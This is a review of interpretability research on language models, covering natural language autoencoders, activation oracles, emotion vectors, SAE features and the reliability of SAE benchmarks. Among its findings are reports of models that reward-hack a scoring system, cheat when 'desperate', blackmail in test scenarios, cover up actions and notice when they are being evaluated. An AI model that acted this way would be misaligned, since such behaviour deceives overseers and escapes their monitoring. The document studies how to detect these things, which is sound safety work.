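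This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. A model that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense at first, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to write these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The warm-up alone is enough to explain 30% to 40% of the variance, and joint training raises this to between 60% and 80%. A penalty also keeps the verbaliser from straying too far from its initial style.

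The warm-up brings human categories, or at least Claude's, into the method. Opus 4.5 generates guesses about what a model might be representing, without access to its activations, and the verbaliser starts by imitating those guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

### How far to believe the descriptions

Because the two models learn together, they could develop a private code in which phrases don't have their usual meaning. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

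They also tested the verbaliser in five settings where they could anticipate some of what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that a reader could infer from the conversation. Scores improved over training, though sometimes only a little. On a classification test, the score of the version for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would do well in all five settings, so the results show that the descriptions are informative but not that an NLA reveals anything hidden.

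Many specific claims in the descriptions are false, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. A likely reason such errors persist is that training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the activation, and a false claim can still do that. The wrong chronicle's name, for example, still indicates that the text concerns Korean royal history. Consistent with this, deleting false but relevant claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, and deleting true claims damaged it most. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more often right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes.

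These checks cover claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Claims about what the model is "thinking" are harder to check. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, a later study of the method, does not classify even implausible descriptions as false. If the verbaliser mentions dogs while the model reads a baking recipe, this is probably a mistake, but the model could be representing dogs there for some reason.

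One way around the problem is to change something that should affect the model's belief and check whether the descriptions change too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 to look more like real requests. The verbaliser's mentions of being tested fell or stayed the same on all 11 sets of prompts. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness also moved the descriptions in the expected direction. However, the measure is not calibrated. In the blackmail scenario, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

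Editing a description provides a causal test. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation, and about half the time the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house". This test has the same weakness as steering with an SAE feature, which it resembles, because it shows that the edited direction affects the output but not that every claim in the description is accurate.

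The most convincing case relied on evidence from outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was probably a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English and answers left in the original language, and found such examples when they searched the training data. A description that leads to such a discovery deserves much more confidence than one that only sounds right, but few claims about a model's internal state can be checked against its training data.

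### Activation oracles and retrieval

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" This is convenient for testing a hypothesis, but the question can suggest an answer. Researchers train oracles on activations paired with questions whose answers are known from the surrounding text. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, small changes in wording shifted scores by up to 10 percentage points, and the oracles sometimes gave confident but made-up answers. An unprompted description that mentions Russian is therefore stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

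Training a verbaliser first made the oracles better than training them from scratch. A simpler preparation, in which the model learned to reproduce the text just before an activation, often worked about as well and took less compute. The NLA method needs a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, the joint training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. SAE features and emotion vectors need far less compute to run on every token.

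In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) ask whether any of this training is necessary. Their system, HARP, stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, with the text around each one. Given an unknown activation, a language model looks up the most similar stored activations and reads the text around them. If many of them concern music, it averages those activations into a music direction, removes that direction from the unknown activation and searches again. A second theme, such as chart positions, may then appear. The language model never sees the text that produced the unknown activation.

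On Gemma 2 9B, HARP covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as many of a passage's main concepts as an SAE and an activation oracle did. It also detected specified concepts better than the oracle on difficult examples and steered about ten times as well as the SAE. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that current trained methods extract little beyond what a search of their training data would find. HARP did poorly on summaries of US laws until Balasubramanian and Feizi added other legal documents to its database. They reasonably present this flexibility as an advantage, but it made the comparison somewhat uneven because the SAE and the oracle had no comparable help.

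The concept-discovery test also covers only what a passage is about. NLAs may offer more when the aim is to find what a model has concluded but left unsaid. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had secretly learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could identify this motive without access to the model's training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA's own training texts never mentioned the flaws, but its verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already had that model's knowledge in its weights. An NLA trained at a later layer did not mention the motive, so a concept's absence from a verbaliser's output is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the model's activations.

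### Emotions or situations?

The results for Claude Mythos Preview raise the question of what the emotion vectors measure, which none of the tools can answer alone. In the cheating experiments, desperation seemed to cause misbehaviour, but in the destructive coding sessions, negative emotions reduced it. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers two explanations.

The first interpretation is that the model has functional emotions, meaning internal representations that influence behaviour roughly as emotions influence people, whether or not the model feels anything. On this interpretation, the "desperate" vector identifies one of these representations, and steering with it acts directly on the cause of the behaviour.

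On the second, the model represents situations, such as having few options left, being monitored or being unable to undo an action. People describe these situations in emotional language, so a vector computed from stories about desperation will partly line up with the representation of having few options. The emotion vector then captures only part of a higher-dimensional representation. Steering with it works when it overlaps enough with the real cause, but a monitor that uses only emotion vectors would miss anything those vectors don't capture.

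Peiris favours the second reading and points to several findings. Steering towards paranoia, an emotion, had the same effect as steering towards perfectionism, a personality trait, which would make sense if both put the model in a situation that calls for care. "Satisfied" rose while the model presented a wrong proof, as if the vector tracked finished work and not success. And steering with "desperate" led to more cheating in calm, orderly text. (Peiris later describes this result as a change in tone without a change in behaviour, which has it backwards.)

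Anthropic also had four Claude models choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600, and measured emotion vectors just before the replies. Preference correlated with arousal in every model (0.35 to 0.43), but its correlation with valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of engagement, not necessarily of positive feeling. This is only weak evidence against functional emotions, since arousal is an emotional dimension too. Two other results from the same data are stronger evidence. For Mythos Preview, an SAE feature for complex intellectual tasks had a correlation of 0.47 with preference, close to the highest positive correlation of any emotion vector (0.50, for "awestruck"), though "indifferent" had a stronger negative one (−0.61). And when Anthropic asked which task would be most helpful, "desperate" had the highest positive correlation with the model's choices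 (0.48). The most likely reason is that the people who most need help are in desperate situations, and the vectors respond to anyone's emotions, including the user's.

Peiris also starts a further test from a geometric result in the system card. The ten emotion vectors closest to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all for unpleasant, intense emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but the cosine was only about 0.13. If Claude's activations had 4,608 dimensions, as Gemma 2 27B's do, this would be well above the typical 0.015 for a random direction. The connection to emotion seems real but small, since only 0.13², or about 1.7%, of the feature's squared length lies along the closest emotion vector.

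The best defense of functional emotions is that the theory allows different negative emotions to have different effects. A relaxed person may be careless, a nervous one may double-check, and a desperate one may cut corners. The blackmail experiments fit this pattern, because adding "desperate" and subtracting "nervous" both led to more blackmail. Satisfaction with a wrong proof also fits the theory, because people feel satisfied when they believe they have succeeded. Peiris objects that a theory which assigns a different emotion to each outcome is hard to falsify. The situational reading is also hard to falsify, because its proponents can always describe the situation in a way that fits the result.

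The two readings may also be more similar than they look. Human emotions depend on how a person judges a situation, and seeing no acceptable way out is a large part of desperation. A representation of having few options that also drives extreme measures would satisfy much of the definition of a functional emotion. The practical disagreement is over whether the emotion vectors capture most of what drives misbehaviour or only a fraction of it, and that share can be measured.

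### Tests that would separate them

Peiris proposes applying each tool to the episodes where Anthropic reported only the other. The first test would run emotion vectors on the cover-ups. If the vectors stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, they miss something important. The self-erasing code is a good example because the verbaliser's descriptions moved from excitement to purely strategic language within one session. Sofroniew and colleagues had already found that the vectors follow the current phrase and keep no lasting record, so Peiris is too strict in expecting a functional emotion to persist through both phases.

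The second test would compare the directions of the concealment features with the emotion vectors, as Anthropic did for risky code. The cosine with the nearest vector could be misleading here, because a feature might overlap slightly with many emotions at once. Ten vectors at right angles to each other, each with a cosine of 0.13, would together account for 17% of a feature's squared length. Ten near-synonyms would account for little more than 1.7%. A better measure is the share that lies anywhere in the space spanned by all 171 emotion vectors:

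share = ‖projection of the feature onto that space‖² / ‖feature‖²

Subtracting the emotion vectors' common average leaves them with at most 170 independent dimensions, so a random direction in 4,608 dimensions would have about 3.7% of its squared length within their span. Emotion probes would barely detect a concealment feature with a share near that figure. Outside researchers could try this on an open model with public SAEs, such as Gemma 2 9B, without waiting for Anthropic.

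The third test would measure SAE features during repeated failure. If features for reward hacking rise before the "desperate" vector or together with it, Peiris would treat desperation as a by-product of the situation. Timing alone can't establish that, because recognising a dead end could cause desperation, which could then cause the cheating. Steering would be more decisive. Researchers could compute one direction from calm characters with no options left and another from desperate characters with plenty of options, remove the overlap between them and steer with each. If only the first direction increased cheating, the view that desperation is a by-product would have much stronger support.

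Anthropic continued to use these tools on later models. For Claude Opus 4.7, it again monitored training transcripts with SAE features, and *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the model's internal emotion representations as positive. For Claude Opus 4.8, *Opus 4.8 Part 2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a mean affect of 6.2 on questions about the model's circumstances, down from 6.8 for Opus 4.7 and 7.2 for Mythos Preview. The model's ratings of its own situation also fell slightly, from 4.60 for Opus 4.7 to 4.44. This agreement between affect and self-ratings is weaker than agreement between emotion vectors and SAE features would be, because an emotion vector read just before a reply largely predicts the reply's emotional content and so is not an independent check on what the model says about itself.

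## What the main SAE benchmark measures

SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) is the standard benchmark for choosing between whole SAE dictionaries, which is a different problem from checking one label. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features each, on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. They scored the SAEs on eight metrics in four groups.

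| Group | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | One or a few features identify a known concept |
| Concept detection | Absorption | General features stay active where narrower ones also apply |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretation | Labels predict when features fire |
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well from rebuilt activations |
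| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Editing one fact leaves related facts alone |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing one class's features harms only that class's probe |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing the features for a misleading cue makes a probe less biased |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Suppressing some features removes hazardous biology knowledge and little else |

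Loss recovered depends on the model's error in predicting the next token. If the error is normally 2.5, rises to 10 when zeros replace the activations, and is 2.8 when the SAE's reconstructions replace them, the score is (10 − 2.8) / (10 − 2.5) = 0.96.

Automated interpretation is a version of the detection test that uses 14 passages per feature, of which ten are random and four activate the feature. A judge that always answered "no" would classify ten of the 14 correctly, scoring about 0.71 without knowing anything about the feature.

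### Computing four of the scores

Sparse probing uses texts that already have labels, such as biographies sorted by profession. For each concept, Karvonen and colleagues compare every feature's average strength on texts with and without the concept. They keep the k features with the largest differences and train a logistic regression on only those features. The score is the regression's accuracy on held-out texts, usually with k = 1. The 35 tasks cover professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics.

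RAVEL tests edits to facts about cities and Nobel laureates. Suppose the aim is to change the country of Paris but not its language. The SAE encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a trained mask selects which feature strengths to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoder turns the edited list back into an activation, and the model continues the text. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The score is

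RAVEL = (share of edits that change the target fact + share of other facts left unchanged) / 2

A supervised method that learns its own directions scores 0.87, which gives a rough ceiling.

TPP uses sets of five classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker, with one probe for each. For each class, the researchers set the N features that contribute most to its probe to zero and then retest all five probes:

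TPP = average fall in the matching probe's accuracy − average fall in the other probes' accuracy

If removing the attorney features lowers the attorney probe from 95% to 80% and the other probes by 2 points on average, the attorney class contributes 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13.

SCR starts with a probe trained on biased data, for instance one in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The probe can rely on gender instead of profession. The researchers remove the N features that contribute most to a separate gender probe, then test the biased probe on data where gender and profession are unrelated:

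SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 65% to 75% and an unbiased probe reaches 95%, the score is (75 − 65) / (95 − 65) = 0.33. In both metrics, "top-50" means that N is 50.

### Better reconstruction without better features

Developers of new SAE designs had mostly compared them on how accurately they rebuild activations at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues found that gains on this measure did not reliably bring gains on the benchmark's other measures. Their main example is Matryoshka SAEs, which rebuilt activations slightly less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but scored best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, TPP and SCR when 40 to 200 features were active per token. Above 200, they often lost this advantage.

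Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and label scores for every design. For most designs they also made disentanglement worse, probably because of feature splitting, but for Matryoshka SAEs they generally improved it. A developer who looked only at reconstruction would therefore have picked the wrong design and might have made the dictionary too large.

The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia 160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and gender poorly. Calling most of these metrics "practical" is also an overstatement, since sparse probing and absorption are diagnostic tests, and simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. Two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, TPP and SCR, turned out to have serious problems.

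### Five runs on the same SAE

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also co-authored SAEBench, audited six of the benchmark's evaluations: sparse probing, TPP, SCR, RAVEL, automated interpretation and sae-probes, a later addition that extends sparse probing to 113 datasets.

The simplest check was to score the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed, so any difference between runs was noise from the metric. The SAE was a public one for Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 features. The table gives the noise as a percentage of the mean and as a standard deviation. It also gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run of each can establish with 95% confidence.

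| Metric | Mean | Variation | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, top-500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.022 | 0.086 |
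| TPP, top-50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, top-500 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because TPP scores start near zero while guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. In absolute terms, TPP at top-50 still varied more than ten times as much as sae-probes.

With s as the standard deviation, the formula for the last column is

minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

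The factor √2 accounts for noise in both SAEs' scores, and 2.78 accounts for estimating s from only five runs. Suppose an old SAE scores 0.094 on TPP at top-50 and a new one scores 0.150. The new score is 60% higher, but the gap of 0.056 is below the minimum of 3.93 × 0.021 = 0.083, so one run of each is not enough to show that the new SAE is better. On sae-probes with k = 1, the same gap would be 14 times the minimum.

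Averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the multiplier to about 2.27 and the minimum to 0.048, so the gap of 0.056 would be large enough to count. Chanin gives a multiplier of 1.6 for three runs, which does not follow from the formula in the same appendix. These thresholds are rules of thumb because the noise differed by up to a factor of two among the four audited SAEs.

### Scores that fall during training

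A repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. The SAEs had 50 or 100 active features per token. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretation and RAVEL improved with training. TPP rose at top-10 but fell for all four SAEs at top-50 and above. SCR at top-10, its usual setting, fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. For one of them, the score fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the period measured.

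Chanin takes a falling score as a sign that the metric is affected by something other than quality. This assumes that longer training improves an SAE, which is reasonable but not certain. Training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, and absorption lowers the training loss, so an SAE could in principle get worse at separating concepts as it trains. Testing this assumption requires data in which the correct features are known.

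Chanin also tested whether the metrics could tell similar SAEs apart, since most new designs are small changes to existing ones. This experiment used four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested groups they trained on at each step. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and divided the variation in every score into three parts:

variant share = variance between variants / (variance between variants + between seeds + between checkpoints)

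In simulations with pure noise, the variant share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20. Four were basic statistics, such as reconstruction error and the proportion of features that are not dead. The other three were RAVEL, sae-probes with one feature, and sae-probes with five features. Twelve more scores gave weak evidence of a difference, and the remaining 15 gave none.

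On nine of the 34 scores, each of the three seeds had a different best variant. Picking winners at random would produce this result on about 13 scores, because three independent picks from four variants all differ 37.5% of the time. Chanin therefore treats the changing winners as an illustration, not as separate evidence.

The variant shares are better evidence, though they may understate how well the metrics work. Real improvement during training counts as variation between checkpoints, which lowers the share. Nobody knows how much the four variants differ in quality, and if they are almost equally good, a metric that cannot separate them is working correctly. Either way, a developer who runs most of these metrics once on similar SAEs should not trust the ranking. Different metrics also ranked the similar SAEs almost independently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with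 0.44 for the four very different SAEs.

### Data with 16,384 known features

SynthSAEBench replaces the language model with artificial activations whose true features are known. Each of its 16,384 features is a random direction. Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which a narrower feature can be active only when the broader one above it is. The rest are independent. Each activation is a weighted sum of the active features' directions, plus a constant. Some features are common and others very rare, as concepts in real text presumably are.

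Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 4,096 features, too few to represent every direction in the data, so it was expected to learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent ones. Two metrics measured its true quality. The first matches the SAE's decoder directions to the real ones and averages the cosine similarities. The second uses F1 to check whether each SAE feature fires when its matching true feature does.

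Sparse probing, TPP and SCR all have artificial equivalents. A sparse-probing task might be to detect feature 1,347, or a combination such as "feature 12 or feature 123", much as "starts with L" covers both capital and lowercase L. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the two measures of true quality. A correlation of 1 means that the score ranks the SAEs in the same order as the true measure.

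| Metric | Correlation with correct directions | Correlation with correct firing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features, k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing for single features, k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, top-10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, top-500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, top-500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

SCR at top-500 ranks better SAEs below worse ones on both measures, which supports the view that its decline during training came from a fault in the metric. Its usual setting, top-10, looks better, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect SAE, which Chanin built with the exact directions and strengths of the 4,096 most frequent features. The correlation at top-10 also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across three altered versions of the data, though each figure comes from only five SAEs.

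At top-10, TPP scores don't show whether an SAE's directions are correct, and they are misleading about whether it fires at the right times. At top-500, the scores track correct directions fairly well but are still higher for SAEs that fire at the wrong times. Chanin recommends against using TPP or SCR at all, which seems right given that both also failed the earlier tests.

Sparse probing did best, correlating at 0.82 with correct directions on tasks that combined features inside and outside the SAE's expected range. But its scores easily approach the maximum. With 16 features, almost every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average cosines with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

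Chanin counts a metric as valid if it tracks either measure of quality. This standard is too lenient for labeling features. A label describes when a feature fires, and sparse probing is weaker on that measure because its probe can set its own threshold and ignore the feature's false positives.

The synthetic test could not cover automated interpretation, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model to edit. Scores on both are repeatable and improve with training, but no comparison with known features shows that a higher score means a better dictionary.

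### SAE probes against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) originally assembled the 113 datasets in sae-probes to test whether SAE features make better probes than raw activations do. Peng and colleagues review this comparison. The tasks range from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar, and three concern emotion, using tweets labelled for worry, happiness or sadness.

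For each task, the researchers built SAE probes from 16 or 128 features of public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They then imitated someone who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the methods tried should improve the test results.

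With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did not improve average performance with scarce or unbalanced data, and they did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more under these conditions, because a small set of meaningful features might prevent overfitting. The main results also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

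When the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase. Its label referred to living rooms and parlours and did not indicate that the feature would miss the phrase in French.

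An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce such a result. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while the ordinary probes still read only the last token, the SAE probes won on 19.6%. Once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, that share fell to 8.7%.

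One result is more favourable to SAEs than the overall conclusion suggests. A single SAE feature that fires on ungrammatical text often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Logistic regression also revealed the labelling errors, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences than logistic regression, which was trained on the faulty labels.

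These results are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a known concept when labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence about whether SAE features match what the model represents. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true features might offer only a small advantage over an ordinary probe.

### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

The benchmark scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a bad SAE would score. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia 1B with SAEs trained on a copy of the model with random weights. The trained model's SAEs did much better on sparse probing and SCR, only slightly better on automated interpretation, and worse on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues caution that TPP scores are not comparable across models, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. After the audit, a fault in TPP looks at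 least as likely to explain the TPP result.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the SAE instead of the language model. They found that features with restricted writing directions received nearly the same label scores as ordinary ones, and they ran the same comparison on reconstruction, sparse probing and RAVEL. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 features on Gemma 2 2B.

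| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, k = 1 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Writing directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Writing directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Reading vectors fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing and RAVEL can usually detect training. In 30 comparisons with baselines across three model layers, fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher 21 times on sparse probing and 20 times on RAVEL, even with only three runs each. Korznikov and colleagues report that random baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But those two baseline scores come from different SAEs, neither of which did well on both metrics.

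More worryingly, the sparse-probing score depends little on whether the SAE's writing directions are trained. Guessing scores 0.50, and an SAE with random writing directions scored 0.69, keeping about 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. With so many features, some will probably line up with any common concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three designs recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all among the most frequent. The test is severe because real activations have thousands of dimensions. But if real SAEs behave at all similarly, concepts that rarely appear in text are the most likely to be missing from a dictionary with good overall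 scores.

To check which half of an SAE each metric tests, Chanin ran a control that shuffled the writing directions, so every feature fired as before but wrote another feature's direction. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and TPP and SCR fell to about zero. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation did not change beyond noise, because they use only the features' firing. Sae-probes is the most reliable metric in the audit, but an SAE could get a perfect score on it and still be useless for steering. If TPP and SCR are excluded, RAVEL is the only one of the six evaluations that tests the writing directions.

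In another control, Chanin gave an SAE random weights and tuned it to have the usual number of active features. It scored clearly below the trained one on all six metrics but still reached 0.745 on sae-probes, compared with 0.881 for the trained SAE. Its score on automated interpretation was 0.69, about what a judge would get by always answering "no".

### One label among thousands

A dictionary can rank highly on SAEBench even if a particular feature in it has the wrong label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label described the names of researchers and scientific authors. Sparse probing doesn't use labels, so this feature would count as a success.

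The automated interpretation score is an average over the labels of 1,000 randomly chosen features. In a dictionary of 65,000 features, one labelled "desperation" has about a 1.5% chance of being in the sample. Even if it were sampled and its label failed completely, the average would fall by at most 0.001, while the minimum reliable difference is 0.016. The benchmark also generates its own labels, so it would not test a published label of "desperation".

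The other metrics need labelled data, and few of the labelled concepts are emotions. The original benchmark includes the sentiment of product reviews, and sae-probes adds the three sets of tweets. A feature could separate worried tweets from the rest by responding to fear, bad news or complaints about work, and it would score the same in each case. None of the tasks requires distinguishing desperation from fear, stress or having few options left.

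SAEBench doesn't cover emotion vectors, which have no encoder, sparsity level or reconstruction to score. AxBench compares similar vectors with SAE features, but its concepts don't come from a list of emotions.

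## Why no common standard has formed

No benchmark tests emotion vectors and SAE features on the same emotions, so nobody can say that a label such as "desperate" has passed or failed. More broadly, Oikarinen and colleagues found that papers on labelling neurons and features use very different metrics, often without justifying them, and that the field has not agreed on one. Researchers could remove some obstacles to a standard fairly easily, but others are harder because they come from the models themselves or from people wanting labels for different purposes.

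### No ground truth

Testing a method requires correct answers to compare its results with, and nobody has them for the concepts in a real language model. Chanin gives this as the reason the field relies on proxy metrics. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have the same problem with verbalisers, since no one can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested.

Researchers can only partly check which concept a direction represents. Artificial data can have known directions, but they contain no emotions. A model with a planted flaw has a known behaviour, but researchers still don't know which directions represent it. Changing one detail of a prompt, such as a dose of Tylenol, shows what a vector responds to, but more than one label usually fits the response.

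Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, see the obstacle as less absolute. They argue that researchers could infer a real model's concepts if an SAE had about as many features as the model has concepts, and if people could verify the features at that level of detail. They admit that both conditions are hard to confirm. The first seems close to circular, because checking it requires knowing how many concepts the model has.

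### No agreed list of concepts

The emotion studies use anything from six labels to 171 words, and psychologists' rival taxonomies don't settle which list is right. The level of detail matters as much as the list. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited flaws in its scoring system, the SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but no clear feature for the idea that connected them. Its labels could all have been correct but still too specific to answer the question.

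Researchers could remove this obstacle by agreeing on a benchmark of, for example, 30 emotions, each with a definition, sample passages and a list of similar emotions. Scores would then be comparable, but they would not show that a model divides emotions the way the benchmark does. If a model has a single direction for being trapped and desperate at once, that direction might score poorly on both "trapped" and "desperate". The benchmark would count two failures, even though researchers had discovered how the model represents the combined emotion.

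### Different purposes

| Purpose | What the label has to guarantee | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Few misses and false alarms on ordinary text | Whether the direction affects the output |
| Steering | A specific effect with little other damage | Whether the direction detects the concept well |
| Discovery | Leads that someone can check | A low error rate |
| Welfare assessment | A connection to some state of the model itself | Whether the label is useful for a task |

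Different uses call for different tests. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms on a million harmless messages, while a researcher looking for unknown concepts might be happy if one label in ten proved useful. In AxBench, linear probes were among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, so a single overall score would have misled people choosing a method for either task.

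Whether an emotion vector's reading is correct can depend on what it is used for. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a blackmail transcript in which the "desperate" vector rose sharply on an email from an executive begging a colleague to keep his affair secret. This is a correct detection for someone searching for desperate situations, but it would be a false positive for someone assessing the model's welfare, because the desperation is the executive's.

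No one can remove this obstacle, because the purposes have different requirements. But researchers could state which purpose each result supports, and a standard could include separate tests for each purpose.

### Different tests on different data

Researchers usually judge emotion vectors by reading the passages that activate them most, comparing the vectors' geometry with human ratings, and steering models with them. They usually judge SAE features by scores for their labels and by benchmarks such as SAEBench. A correlation with human valence ratings cannot be compared with a detection accuracy.

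The differences between neurons, probes and SAE features are the easiest obstacle to remove. Oikarinen and colleagues treat all three as functions that turn an input into a number. An evaluation then requires choosing a metric, a source of concept labels, the unit to score (whole texts or single tokens), and the texts to use. They fitted the evaluations from 19 earlier studies into this framework.

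Researchers could therefore test the "desperate" vector and an SAE feature labelled "desperation" on the same 10,000 passages, with the same people marking which passages show desperation. An SAE feature is off at zero, but an emotion vector gives every token a positive or negative projection, so computing F1 for the vector would require a threshold chosen on separate data. The area under the precision-recall curve needs no threshold, and it passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks. Their framework covers only when a unit responds, so the effects of steering would still need a separate test.

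### Fixing the objective first

Zhang and Wang think the field has been adding metrics without first deciding what SAE features are for. They propose an "atomic interpretable unit basis" as the objective, meaning a set of basic units that people can understand and use to explain a model's behaviour.

They illustrate the need for such units with the word "Socrates" in the argument that Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, and therefore Socrates is mortal. If an explanation attributes the model's answer to that token, it could mean the name, the subject of the sentence, a logical variable or even the capital letter. Neurons have a similar problem, but an SAE can learn new units, ideally with one feature for each concept. Zhang and Wang derive five criteria from this ideal:

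| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Each concept has at most one feature |
| Completeness | Each concept has at least one feature |
| Monosemanticity | Each feature represents at most one concept |
| No dead units | Each feature represents at least one concept |
| Per-input sparsity | Few features are active on any one input |

The first four together describe a one-to-one match between features and concepts. If a layer had 120 concepts, a dictionary with 100 features would have to omit or combine some of them, and one with 150 features would have at least 30 duplicates or dead features. Sparsity has a separate justification, which is that nobody could read an explanation that listed a thousand active features, even if the match were perfect.

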